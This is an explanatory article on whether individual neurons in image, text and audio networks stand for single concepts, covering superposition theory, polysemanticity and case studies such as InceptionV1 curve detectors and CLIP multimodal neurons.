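# Whether Individual Neurons Stand for Single Concepts: Evidence from Deep Networks and Audio Models

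## What it means for a neuron to stand for one concept

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence, a photograph or a sound recording, into an output through many simple calculations arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a new list. A neuron is one entry in such a list, and its value for a given input is its activation. Some neurons have high activations mainly for inputs that a person could name, such as the sound "m" or a dog's bark. Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one such thing, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. It is still an open question how common monosemantic neurons are in trained networks and how strictly the description fits them.

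### Neurons, layers and the residual stream

A neuron multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinearity, a fixed function such as one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network does well on its examples. Because nobody sets the weights by hand, people have to find out afterwards what any particular neuron responds to.

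Most current text and speech models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into a sequence of positions (pieces of words in text, short stretches of time in audio) and keeps a list of numbers for each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this list the residual stream: a running sum that every layer reads from and adds its own result to. The layers come in pairs. An attention layer moves information between positions, and then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP block, works on each position separately. In the notation of Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, slightly simplified, the MLP block computes

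$$a = \sigma\left(W_{fc}\,\gamma(h) + b_{fc}\right), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{proj}\,a + b_{proj}$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one position, and $\gamma$ rescales it. The matrix $W_{fc}$ holds the incoming weights, one row for each neuron, and the nonlinearity $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately. The list $a$ contains the neurons' activations, and $W_{proj}$ converts them into a vector that the model can add to the residual stream. "Neuron" normally means one entry of $a$, the value just after the nonlinearity. *wav2vec 2.0* (2020) describes a speech model whose BASE version has 12 blocks, 768 numbers in the residual stream and 3,072 neurons in each MLP block, for a total of 36,864 neurons. According to Elhage and colleagues, this ratio of four neurons to one residual coordinate is typical.

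We have less reason to expect individual entries of $h$ to be meaningful than entries of $a$. If the whole residual stream were rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before. This doesn't work for $a$, because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately. The neurons therefore have what the field calls a privileged basis, which gives some reason to expect single neurons to have distinct meanings but doesn't guarantee it.

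### How sound enters a model

A recording starts as a waveform, a list of amplitudes measured at regular intervals. Speech is normally measured 16,000 times a second (University of Toronto lecture slides, 2026). Models greatly shorten this list before the transformer layers process it.

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, first converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a grid that shows how strong each range of frequencies is at each moment. *Optimizing Multi-Stuttered Speech Classification* (2024) goes through the steps:

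1. Cut the waveform into short, overlapping frames.
2. Apply a Fourier transform to each frame, which gives the strength of every frequency in it.
3. Add up the energy within a set of overlapping bands. The bands follow the Mel scale, which divides low frequencies more finely than high ones, roughly as human hearing does.
4. Take the logarithm, which narrows the gap between loud and quiet.

Whisper's frames last 25 milliseconds and start every 10 milliseconds, and the grid has 80 bands, according to *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022). The grid then goes through two small convolution layers, which slide one set of weights along the input. The second layer moves two steps at a time, so the transformer gets one position for every 20 milliseconds, or 1,500 for each 30-second segment that Whisper processes.

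Models of everyday sound often divide the grid differently. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer, built for sound classification (Gong, Chung and Glass, 2021, *AST*), uses 128 bands and divides the grid into overlapping squares of 16 bands by 16 frames. Each position in that model therefore covers a limited range of frequencies and about a sixth of a second of sound. wav2vec 2.0 does not use a spectrogram. Its seven convolution layers turn the raw waveform into one vector about every 20 milliseconds, and each vector covers 25 milliseconds of sound. *Stride-k Subsampling* (2026) lists two other widely studied speech models, HuBERT and WavLM, as having the same front end.

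A neuron in an audio model has a separate activation for every position in a clip. If each position covers 20 milliseconds, five seconds of barking give 250 values. To say that a neuron "fires on barks", a researcher has to average those values or take the largest. Gurnee and colleagues point out that averaging over text cannot distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns. Similarly, averaging over audio could make a neuron that responds only to the sharp onset of a bark look like one that responds to the whole bark.

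For speech, the concept is often a phoneme. Stanford's course *Spoken Language Processing* distinguishes a phone, which is any distinct speech sound, from a phoneme, which is a speech sound that affects meaning, so that replacing it with another changes the word, as when "mat" becomes "bat". The phoneme "m" covers many physically different sounds because its pronunciation varies with the speaker and the neighboring vowels. A neuron for that phoneme would have to respond to all of these sounds but not to "n".

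### One concept or several

In this line of research, a concept is a property of the input that most people would recognise and could name. Gurnee and colleagues found a plausible monosemantic neuron in Pythia, a family of language models. It is active on French text and close to inactive on everything else. The standard polysemantic example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. In that model, a "neuron" is one channel of a convolution layer, a filter that the network applies at every place in the image. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs.

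A neuron that responds to both cats and cars might be detecting something they share. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, considers sleekness as an example. If the neuron detected sleekness, images generated to activate it strongly should also include snakes and ferrets, but they contain only cats and cars. Olah and colleagues likewise report no common element in their own synthesised images, which show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

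The check is harder in audio, where unrelated sources can share physical properties. In *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) studied a general-purpose audio model trained without labels and found neurons specific to particular classes of sound. These neurons also showed shared responses across categories, such as to speech attributes and musical pitch. Suppose a neuron responds to high voices and to high notes on a flute. It is polysemantic if the available labels are "speech" and "flute", but may be monosemantic if "high pitch" is added. I do not think a statistic alone can settle this, because someone has to choose which concepts to test.

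### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that a neuron responds only to French is different from the claim that it is the only neuron that responds to French, and either can be true without the other. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) conflates the two. It describes monosemanticity as a one-to-one match between neurons and concepts, but its formal condition requires only that a neuron activate for inputs sharing one concept, so ten neurons could all meet the condition for the same concept.

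For the curve detectors in InceptionV1, the first claim holds but the second fails. Olah and colleagues found a family of neurons that each respond to curves at one orientation and together cover the full circle. Each neuron has a narrow, nameable role, but none represents curves in general. Gurnee and colleagues found a case in the early layers of Pythia where both claims fail. Three neurons respond to the phrase "social security", and each also responds to many unrelated phrases. No single neuron identifies the phrase reliably, but the sum of the three activations separates it almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers observed. Storing more concepts than there are neurons, with each concept spread over several neurons, is called superposition.

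### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who says that monosemanticity holds reliably could mean any of these:

1. Existence: some neurons in a trained network respond to one concept.
2. Prevalence: most neurons do.
3. Full range: the neurons respond to that concept alone at every level of activation, weak as well as strong.
4. Exclusive use: the network uses each of these neurons for that concept and for nothing else.

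The definition of a monosemantic neuron already includes the claim that it stands for one concept across its full range of activation. That claim needs stating separately because much of the evidence that such neurons exist, and of how common they are, comes from top-activating examples, the inputs on which a neuron's activation is highest. Gurnee and colleagues show that these examples can badly mislead. They recorded one Pythia neuron's activations on 10 billion tokens (word pieces) of text, and 16 of the top 20 examples were fragments of German words beginning "Schönhe". At lower activations, the neuron fires on a huge variety of unrelated phrases, so the top examples alone would wrongly suggest that it stands for a bit of German.

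Even careful studies leave some doubt about whether a neuron stands for only one concept. Olah and colleagues tested their curve detectors in seven ways and still allowed that other stimuli might activate them, if those stimuli were rare or produced weaker activations. Gurnee and colleagues say that the French neuron looks monosemantic, but that proving it would require defining French and searching billions of tokens. The neuron already fires on French names in text that is not French.

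Exclusive use concerns what later layers do with a neuron's activation. Kawamura and colleagues confirmed that their class-specific neurons affect how well the model classifies sounds. Showing exclusive use also requires evidence that removing a neuron does not impair the model's performance on anything unrelated to the neuron's concept.

### A selective neuron can be a poor sign of its concept

Selectivity is how much more a neuron responds to one class of input than to others. It is a matter of degree, and a neuron can have a great deal of it without being monosemantic. Take a neuron that fires on 90% of dog barks and on 2% of all other clips, in a collection where barks make up 1% of the clips. Out of 10,000 clips, 100 are barks, and the neuron fires on 90 of them. It also fires on 198 of the other 9,900. The share of its firings that are barks, which statisticians call precision, is

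$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.01}{0.90 \times 0.01 + 0.02 \times 0.99} = \frac{90}{288} \approx 31\%$$

So more than two thirds of the time when this neuron fires, there is no bark. A common selectivity index does not reveal this problem. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, take the neuron's mean activation on the class that activates it most, subtract its mean activation on everything else, and divide by the sum of the two. If firing counts as 1 and silence as 0, the bark neuron scores $(0.90 - 0.02)/(0.90 + 0.02) \approx 0.96$ out of 1.

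Precision depends on the mix of clips as well as on the neuron. If half the clips were barks, 98% of the neuron's firings would be on barks. Gong and colleagues tested their model on ESC-50, a set of 2,000 recordings in 50 classes. An average class there makes up 2% of the clips, and if barks did too, precision would be 48%. If barks were 1% of the clips, the neuron would have to fire on only about 0.1% of the other clips to reach 90% precision, a twentieth of its actual rate.

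Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found a neuron of this type in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They used 721,536 images that the network classifies correctly, of which 1,241 (0.17%) show Monarch butterflies. One neuron scored above 0.9 on the selectivity index, and 59 of its 60 top-activating images were Monarchs. But those 59 are only 5% of the Monarch images, and another 72 produced zero activation. When the researchers lowered the activation threshold to best balance including Monarchs against excluding other images, more than 99% of the images above it showed something else.

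A neuron can have low precision without being polysemantic. The bark neuron's 198 false alarms might be scattered, faint responses with no meaning, or they might all be coughs, or "bark" might be too narrow a name for what the neuron detects. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that picked out the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly on their test set, yet in raw text such titles accounted for less than half of its firings. The rest were section titles. Deciding which of these cases applies requires looking at the errors.

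### Why it matters, and how researchers study it

Elhage and colleagues hope to work out what a network computes, much as a programmer recovers source code from a compiled program, partly to find harmful behaviour before users do. Monosemantic neurons would make this far easier, because a researcher could label each neuron once and then read the weight between two neurons as a relationship between two concepts. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections, which nobody can consider individually.

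The claim that a neuron represents only one concept is easy to confuse with the claim that no other neuron represents that concept, and both matter more when editing a model. Switching off a "bark" neuron that also responds to coughs damages the model's handling of coughs. If several other neurons also represent barks, the edit may not even remove that concept.

Researchers have studied the question through theory, close inspection of single neurons, counts across whole networks, and selectivity statistics on labelled data. They have also switched neurons off or amplified them, compared neurons with directions that a second network (a sparse autoencoder) learns from the activations, and trained networks to form single-concept neurons.

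## Theory of when a concept gets its own neuron

During training, a network's nonlinearity favours giving each concept its own neuron, while a shortage of neurons favours mixing concepts together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed both pressures in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and much of the later theory starts from their model. They write "feature" instead of "concept" because a feature need not be something a person could name. Their preferred working definition of a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit this is slightly circular.

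### Why a nonlinearity favours single neurons

Suppose a layer represents two features whose values are never negative, using two neurons with ReLU, the nonlinearity that turns negative numbers into zero. If each neuron receives one feature, ReLU passes both values on unchanged. If the features are rotated by 45 degrees, the neurons instead receive $(x_1+x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(x_1-x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. An input with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$ then gives 0.71 and −0.71, and ReLU turns the second into zero. An input with both features at 0.5 gives 0.71 and 0. The rotation preserves all the information, but ReLU discards some of it, so the next layer receives the same two numbers for both inputs and cannot distinguish them. Giving each feature its own neuron avoids this loss, which is why a privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons.

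A large enough bias removes this pressure by keeping both sums positive, where ReLU changes nothing. The rotated arrangement then works as well as the aligned one. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy networks learned such biases whenever the task did not need the nonlinearity.

### Residual-stream coordinates are a different case

In theory the residual stream has no privileged basis, so each feature should spread over all $d$ coordinates, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size in each. In wav2vec 2.0 BASE, where $d = 768$, that is under 4%.

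In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) found that the coordinates of a real language model don't behave as they would if features lay in random directions. The model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates, and in a typical layer, 20 to 60 of those coordinates reached extreme values. The researchers also measured kurtosis, a statistic that equals 3 for a bell curve and rises when extreme values are more common. Features in random directions should give a kurtosis of 3. The model's values were far higher, but dropped to almost exactly 3 when the researchers measured the same activations along randomly rotated axes.

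They then tested the possible causes:

- They replaced the layer normalisation, which depends slightly on the axes, with a version that does not. The extreme values stayed.
- They rotated a trained model's weights to see whether rounding errors made some axes better than others. The loss (the error that training minimises) barely changed.
- They trained new models with a random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. These models learned equally well, and the kurtosis in their residual streams was about 3.

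The most likely remaining cause of the privileged basis was Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales the update to each weight separately and so depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. The researchers called this conclusion provisional. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports it with a 12-million-parameter model that had no privileged basis in its residual stream when trained with plain gradient descent (SGD) instead of Adam.

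A residual coordinate can therefore take unusually large values without representing anything. In a speech model's residual stream, the training algorithm alone may explain such values.

### The toy model

The 2022 toy model takes a list $x$ of $n$ features, compresses it into a hidden layer $h$ of $m$ numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and tries to recover the original list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx + b)$$

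Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction that represents feature $i$ in the hidden layer. Written out for one feature, the output is

$$x'_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|W_i\|^2 x_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (W_i \cdot W_j)\,x_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the feature itself, and the sum is interference from the other features. Interference vanishes when the directions are perpendicular, but a layer with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ perpendicular directions. Superposition uses more than $m$ directions, so some of them overlap. In a large layer the overlaps can be slight, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

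Elhage and colleagues varied two properties of the features. Sparsity is the probability $S$ that a feature is absent (value 0); otherwise its value is random between 0 and 1. Importance is the weight $I_i$ on feature $i$'s squared error in the loss, $\sum_i I_i(x_i - x'_i)^2$.

A linear version of the network, without the ReLU, served as a check. It always kept the $m$ most important features and dropped the rest, however sparse the features were. With the ReLU, sparsity changed the result. In a network with five features and two dimensions, dense features gave the same solution as the linear case, with one dimension for each of the two most important features. When features were absent 80% of the time, the network represented four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

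Sparsity matters because ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. If only one feature is present and its direction points away from the others, its interference with them is negative, so ReLU removes it without causing an error. Errors arise mainly when several features are present together, which becomes rare as features become sparse.

### Three features in two dimensions

A small case with three equally important features, a two-dimensional hidden layer, and zero bias shows the trade-off exactly. Each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise.

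A network could give two features a dimension each and drop the third. Its output for the dropped feature is always 0, so the squared error is 1 whenever that feature is present. The expected squared error is $p$.

Alternatively, the three features could share the two dimensions, with directions of length 1 placed 120 degrees apart. Any two directions then have an inner product of $\cos 120° = -\tfrac12$. The error depends on how many features are present:

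- With none or one, there is no error. If only the first is present, the three sums are $1, -\tfrac12, -\tfrac12$, and ReLU turns them into $1, 0, 0$.
- With two, each present feature comes out as $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, and the absent one correctly comes out as 0. The squared errors add up to $\tfrac12$. This happens with probability $3p^2(1-p)$.
- With three, every sum is $1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 = 0$. The network misses all three features, an error of 3, with probability $p^3$.

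The expected cost of sharing is

$$\tfrac12 \cdot 3p^2(1-p) + 3p^3 = 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$$

At $p = 0.1$ this loss is 0.0165, compared with 0.1 for dropping a feature. Sharing has the lower loss until $p$ reaches about 0.46. With a bias, the network that drops a feature could output that feature's average value $p$ instead of 0. This would lower its loss to $p(1-p)$, or 0.09 at $p = 0.1$, which is still more than five times the loss from sharing.

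As a compromise, one feature can also get a dimension to itself while the other two share the second dimension by pointing in opposite directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes such a pair and finds a loss of $2p^2$, because the two features cancel when both are present.

| Probability $p$ | All three share | One alone, two share | One dropped |
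|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0165 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.072 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 0.336 | 0.32 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.864 | 0.72 | 0.6 |

Of these arrangements, sharing among all three is best when $p$ is below one third, and the compromise is best when $p$ is between one third and one half. So one feature can have a dimension to itself while the other two share, even though all three are equally common and equally important.

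To see what a single coordinate does in the 120-degree arrangement, point the first feature along the first axis. The two hidden numbers are then

$$h_1 = x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3, \qquad h_2 \approx 0.87\,(x_2 - x_3)$$

The first coordinate responds to all three features and the second to two. Rotating the axes would still leave every coordinate responding to at least two features. A coordinate ignores a feature only if the feature's direction is perpendicular to the coordinate's axis, and at most one of the three directions can be perpendicular to any given axis.

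These coordinates are not neurons in the usual sense, because the hidden layer has no nonlinearity and the ReLU acts only on the output. Rotating $h$ changes the mixture in each coordinate but leaves $W^TW$, and therefore the output, unchanged. The meaningful part of the solution is therefore the angles between the directions.

The reverse mistake is to infer superposition from neurons that respond to several features. If a layer with two neurons represents two features along perpendicular directions, each 45 degrees from the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though each feature could have its own neuron. Shi and colleagues do not count this as superposition because their definition requires the directions to overlap. It also requires a single decoder to recover every feature's value to a set accuracy. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* says that many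 researchers and grantmakers wrongly treat superposition and polysemanticity as the same thing. A layer that represents more features than it has neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but polysemanticity can also have other causes.

### When the hidden layer has real neurons

Elhage and colleagues next applied a ReLU to the hidden layer too, which turns its coordinates into neurons. They trained 1,000 networks with five neurons on ten features of decreasing importance, and the way the best network used its neurons depended on how often features were present. When features were present at least half the time, every neuron was monosemantic. When they were present 20% to 50% of the time, the three most important features kept their own neurons while the next three shared the remaining two. At 5% to 8%, all five neurons were polysemantic.

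This network barely needed its hidden ReLU, so they trained another on a task that does need it, computing the absolute value of each input. An exact solution uses two neurons per feature, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so the network's 40 neurons could compute at most 20 of its 100 features exactly. The neurons were monosemantic when features were present at least 30% of the time. A few became slightly polysemantic at 10%, and all were highly polysemantic at 0.1%. Between those two levels, some neurons were monosemantic and others polysemantic, and the monosemantic ones tended to represent the most important features.

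Many of the mixed neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for others. Such a neuron's strongest activations nearly all come from the primary feature, while its weaker activations come from a mix of features. The Pythia neuron that looked like a detector of German word fragments shows this pattern. If the pattern is common in trained networks, top-activating examples will systematically make neurons look more monosemantic than they are.

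### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain why some features get a whole dimension and others a part of one. They define the capacity of feature $i$ as the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1. In the 120-degree arrangement, each feature has a capacity of $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = \tfrac23$, and the three capacities add up to the two available dimensions. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions, so the features must divide a limited amount of capacity. At the lowest loss, a small increase in capacity would reduce the loss equally for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature for which the reduction would still be larger than this at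 a capacity of 1 keeps a full dimension, and a feature for which it would be smaller even at zero capacity gets none.

Whether any sharing occurs depends on how quickly returns diminish. Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that squares its hidden values. Let $v_i$ be a feature's importance, $k$ its kurtosis, and $\lambda$ the importance above which a feature earns a full dimension. Features share dimensions if

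$$\frac{2\lambda}{k-1} < v_i < \lambda$$

If a feature is present with probability $p$ and, when present, is equally likely to be plus or minus some fixed value, its kurtosis is $1/p$. When $p$ is 0.1, features with between 22% and 100% of the threshold importance share dimensions. When $p$ is 0.01, the range starts at 2%. When $p$ is one third or more, the range is empty, so every feature has either a full dimension or none.

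The exact boundaries depend on the network. The Redwood Research group behind the capacity work found that phase diagrams, which chart the outcome for each combination of sparsity and importance, vary considerably with the nonlinearity. More recent work on the original toy model gives the same broad picture. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) gives every feature equal importance and still describes a phase in which the network drops some features while the rest overlap. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) found that more frequent features tend to be better represented, and that most directions have lengths close to either 1 or 0. It also found that weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights, changed how much superposition formed.

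### Mixed neurons when there is room for every feature

In all these accounts, concepts share neurons because the network has too few dimensions. Lecomte et al., in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that a neuron can come to represent several concepts even when there are enough dimensions, because of chance in the random initial weights. They call this incidental polysemanticity.

The preliminary report *Incidental polysemanticity* describes the mechanism in a network much like the 2022 toy model. The network has at least as many neurons as features, no biases, and a penalty on the sum of the absolute activations in the hidden layer (an L1 penalty). This penalty, rather than a nonlinearity, favors aligning features with individual neurons. Training pushes each of a feature's weights up in proportion to the weight's size, while the penalty pushes them all down by a fixed amount. Weights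 above a threshold grow and those below it shrink, until each feature is left with one neuron, usually the one that had the largest weight at the start.

Two features have the same strongest neuron with probability $1/m$. If their weights on it have the same sign, the features interfere and at least one weight quickly drops to zero. If the signs are opposite, the output ReLU removes the interference and nothing separates the two features. With $n$ features there are about $n^2/2$ pairs, and half of the shared neurons have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is roughly

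$$\frac{n^2}{2} \times \frac{1}{m} \times \frac12 = \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the counts of mixed neurons fitted this formula fairly well. The formula gives 64 mixed neurons for a network with 256 neurons and still gives 4 for one with 4,096, which has 16 neurons for every feature.

One reader objected that the training data never contained two features at once, so features could share a neuron without hurting performance. The reader predicted that incidental polysemanticity would become much rarer, perhaps vanish, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely co-occur in practice, but agreed that someone should measure the effect. They also acknowledged that L1 penalties are uncommon in modern networks. Lecomte et al. later showed that noise in the neurons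 can produce incidental polysemanticity too. These results show that incidental polysemanticity is possible, but nobody in this exchange could say how much of the polysemanticity in real networks is incidental.

### Different causes call for different remedies

If neurons mix features because there are too few neurons, adding more should help, since each feature can have its own neuron once there are as many neurons as features. Adding neurons helps much less if the mixing happens by chance. By the formula above, a network with 256 features needs more than 16,000 neurons before the expected number of mixed neurons falls below one.

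Changing the course of training, by contrast, suits neurons that are mixed by chance better than those mixed because room is scarce. For a neuron mixed by chance, the preliminary report suggests copying it, halving the outgoing weights of both versions, adding a little noise to their incoming weights, and training further, in the hope that each version takes over one feature. This need not reduce performance, because the network already has room for both features. When room is scarce, separating two features means dropping or degrading something else. Elhage and colleagues could remove superposition from their toy networks, but the loss went up. Other researchers have engineered toy networks to be monosemantic.

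Elhage and colleagues used an L1 penalty to remove superposition, but in the work on incidental polysemanticity, the same penalty drives the process that leaves two features on one neuron. This is why it matters what causes a neuron to represent more than one feature.

It is unclear whether one can tell from a finished network which cause was at work. Comparing networks trained from different random starts might help. Chance collisions should involve different pairs of features each time, whereas in the 2022 toy networks, correlations in the data strongly influenced which features shared a dimension. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions, while those that did tended to take perpendicular ones. But scarcity can also produce arbitrary pairings when many features are alike, so pairings that change from run to run would not prove that chance was the cause.

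### Storing features and computing with them

Most of the toy networks described so far only store features and read them back. The neurons in an MLP block also compute new features, which seems to require more dimensions. Shi and colleagues cite a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) for certain families of yes-or-no features. The number of dimensions needed to store such features grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. Under assumptions about its depth and parameters, a network of width $m$ can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ of them, which still allows far more features than neurons.

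Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training finds such solutions. In a 2025 toy model called compressed computation, a network with one hidden layer is trained to compute more ReLU functions than it has neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) argues that the trained network does not actually do this. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) agrees about the original version but reports a different result when training minimises the fourth power of the errors instead of the square. Four errors of one half add as much to a squared loss as one error of 1, but only a quarter as much to a fourth-power loss, so the fourth-power loss discourages ignoring a function completely. To check this explanation, the researchers replaced the trained weights with hand-designed codes of the same form and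 got a loss only 1.1 to 1.2 times as high.

The second paper also says that, until very recently, no toy model had developed computation in superposition through training. Elhage and colleagues were less strict and counted their absolute-value network as an example. The theory of stored features is therefore better supported than the theory of neurons that compute, and the neurons whose meaning is in question are the ones that compute.

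### Predictions for real networks

The theory predicts that important, common features get their own neurons, that rare features share neurons, and that one layer can contain both kinds of neuron. Elhage and colleagues argue that this fits what researchers see. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises with depth, and deeper layers detect rarer things. Neurons in the first MLP block of language models are often extremely polysemantic, perhaps because that block has to separate rare cases such as the word "die" in English, German, Dutch and Afrikaans. But these patterns were known before the toy model existed, so they are weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The toy results also suggested that training a network to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes) should reduce superposition, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025)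 found that it doesn't always do so in trained networks.

Applying the theory to a particular network requires knowing how many features there are, how often each is present, and how much each matters to the loss. None of these can be learned from the architecture. The number of features alone makes a large difference. If the formula for chance collisions carried over to the 3,072 neurons of an MLP block in wav2vec 2.0 BASE, 40 features would almost never produce a mixed neuron, 1,000 would produce about 80, and 3,072 would produce about 770.

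The theory suggests some testable expectations for sound. Properties such as loudness are good candidates for neurons of their own because most frames contain energy in many frequency bands. Sirens are absent from nearly all recordings, which favours representing them with shared neurons unless the task makes them important. Phonemes are harder to predict because recognising speech depends on them heavily, but a single speaker produces them one at a time, so they would rarely interfere if they shared neurons.

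## Close inspection of single neurons in image and text networks

Single-concept neurons are possible in theory, but theory cannot identify them in a trained network. The most direct way to find one is to choose a neuron and look at what activates it. In its work on image networks, OpenAI ran a large dataset through the network and collected the examples that activated the neuron most. It also used feature visualisation, which adjusts the pixels of an image in small steps to increase the neuron's activation. The researcher then names the pattern and tests the name on new inputs.

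Top-activating examples may share a feature that has no effect on the neuron, such as a background that often accompanies the real cause. A synthesised image contains mostly features that raise the activation, but it doesn't show which inputs activate the neuron weakly.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *Curve Detectors*, one of the most thorough case studies, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) spent months studying ten neurons in a single layer of InceptionV1. They wanted to show that curves themselves activate these neurons, that many kinds of curve do so, and that nothing unrelated does.

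The researchers did most of their manual work on one neuron, 3b:379. Many of its top-activating images are clocks, so they checked whether it was a clock detector. They multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous layer by its weight into 3b:379 to see how much each one contributed. They then synthesised pictures of what the main contributors respond to, and these showed curves.

The researchers also drew curves by computer. Some simple drawings pushed the activation 24 standard deviations above its average on real images, and changes in colour or brightness made little difference. Sharp angles activated the neuron more weakly, and the peak activation rose as they rounded the corner into an arc. But tiny changes in orientation or curvature sometimes had a dramatic effect on the activation, so the neuron does not detect even curves robustly.

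To look for a second concept at lower activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. The sample had a fixed number of images from each band of activation. Clear curves at the right orientation were most common in the strongest bands, and flatter or slightly rotated curves were common in the weaker ones. But many images that activated the neuron had no curve that he could see.

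These images matter because weak activations vastly outnumber strong ones. The researchers estimated how much each kind of image contributes to the neuron's average activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on 90 images and 100 on ten others. The ten strong activations are a tenth of the total number, but they supply 1,000 of the 1,900 units of activation. By this measure, clear and imperfect curves together made up 55% of the output of 3b:379. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise. Their pictures revealed faint curves in many of the images, and Cammarata had started to see afterimages from looking at so many curves. Their explanation is plausible, but it depends on how they interpreted their own pictures.

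A follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), also tested the explanation by building artificial curve neurons. The researchers worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 detects curves, then built the artificial neurons by hand on the same principles. These responded to synthetic curves of various radii and orientations much as the real neurons did. If the explanation were badly wrong, the responses would probably not have matched so well.

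In the next layer, a neuron called 4a:406 looked like a curve detector with confusing responses at two other angles. Its dataset examples showed the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. The neuron is polysemantic if interpreted as a curve detector, but it may respond to a single concept, tilted circles.

### People and places in CLIP

CLIP is an OpenAI system that pairs an image network with a text network and learns to match pictures from the internet with their captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines the last convolution layer of the image network, where a neuron is again one channel. Some neurons in this layer respond to the same subject in many forms. One is active for photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, photographs of spiders, and pictures of the word "spider".

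Goh and colleagues looked most closely at a neuron for Donald Trump. They collected about 650 images from across its range of activation and labelled them without seeing the activations. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images related to Trump. They then searched the web for photographs of 11 public figures speaking at a microphone. Photographs of Trump activated the neuron most strongly, and those of close associates such as Mike Pence activated it less. Whether this neuron is monosemantic depends on whether "Trump and things associated with him" counts as one concept. Goh and colleagues think of such neurons as detecting topics, and they avoid the term "concept neuron" because it might encourage people to read too much into them.

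A neuron for East Africa fit a single concept less clearly. The team labelled more than 400 images and found that the strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, while medium activations, which are much more common, mostly reflected people's ethnicity. The researchers suggest that a flag is stronger evidence of a region than a person's appearance, but rarer. On that reading, the neuron responds to two kinds of evidence for one concept. The region itself is uncertain, since the country name that activates the neuron most strongly is Ghana, which is in West Africa.

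The researchers also used what they learned about individual neurons to help predict errors by the whole system. One neuron responds to waste containers, to words such as "trash", and to necklaces. When the researchers printed "trash" over 1,000 test images, a classifier built on CLIP's image network labelled 95.4% of them as waste containers. This shows that the network treats the word as evidence for the object, but not that this neuron alone caused the errors.

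### Context neurons in Pythia

There are similar cases in language models. By 2017, researchers had reported a single neuron that tracks the sentiment of reviews. Gurnee and colleagues later searched the Pythia models for neurons that track the kind of text in the input. They started with a concept and looked for a matching neuron, rather than the reverse. They labelled passages by language, programming language or source. To find the neuron that best predicted each label, they trained classifiers that could use only one neuron.

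The researchers expected such properties to have neurons of their own. Knowing that a passage is French helps predict nearly every word in it, so interference with that information would hurt many predictions. The search averaged activations over whole passages, so the researchers then checked every token to rule out a neuron that responded only to French nouns.

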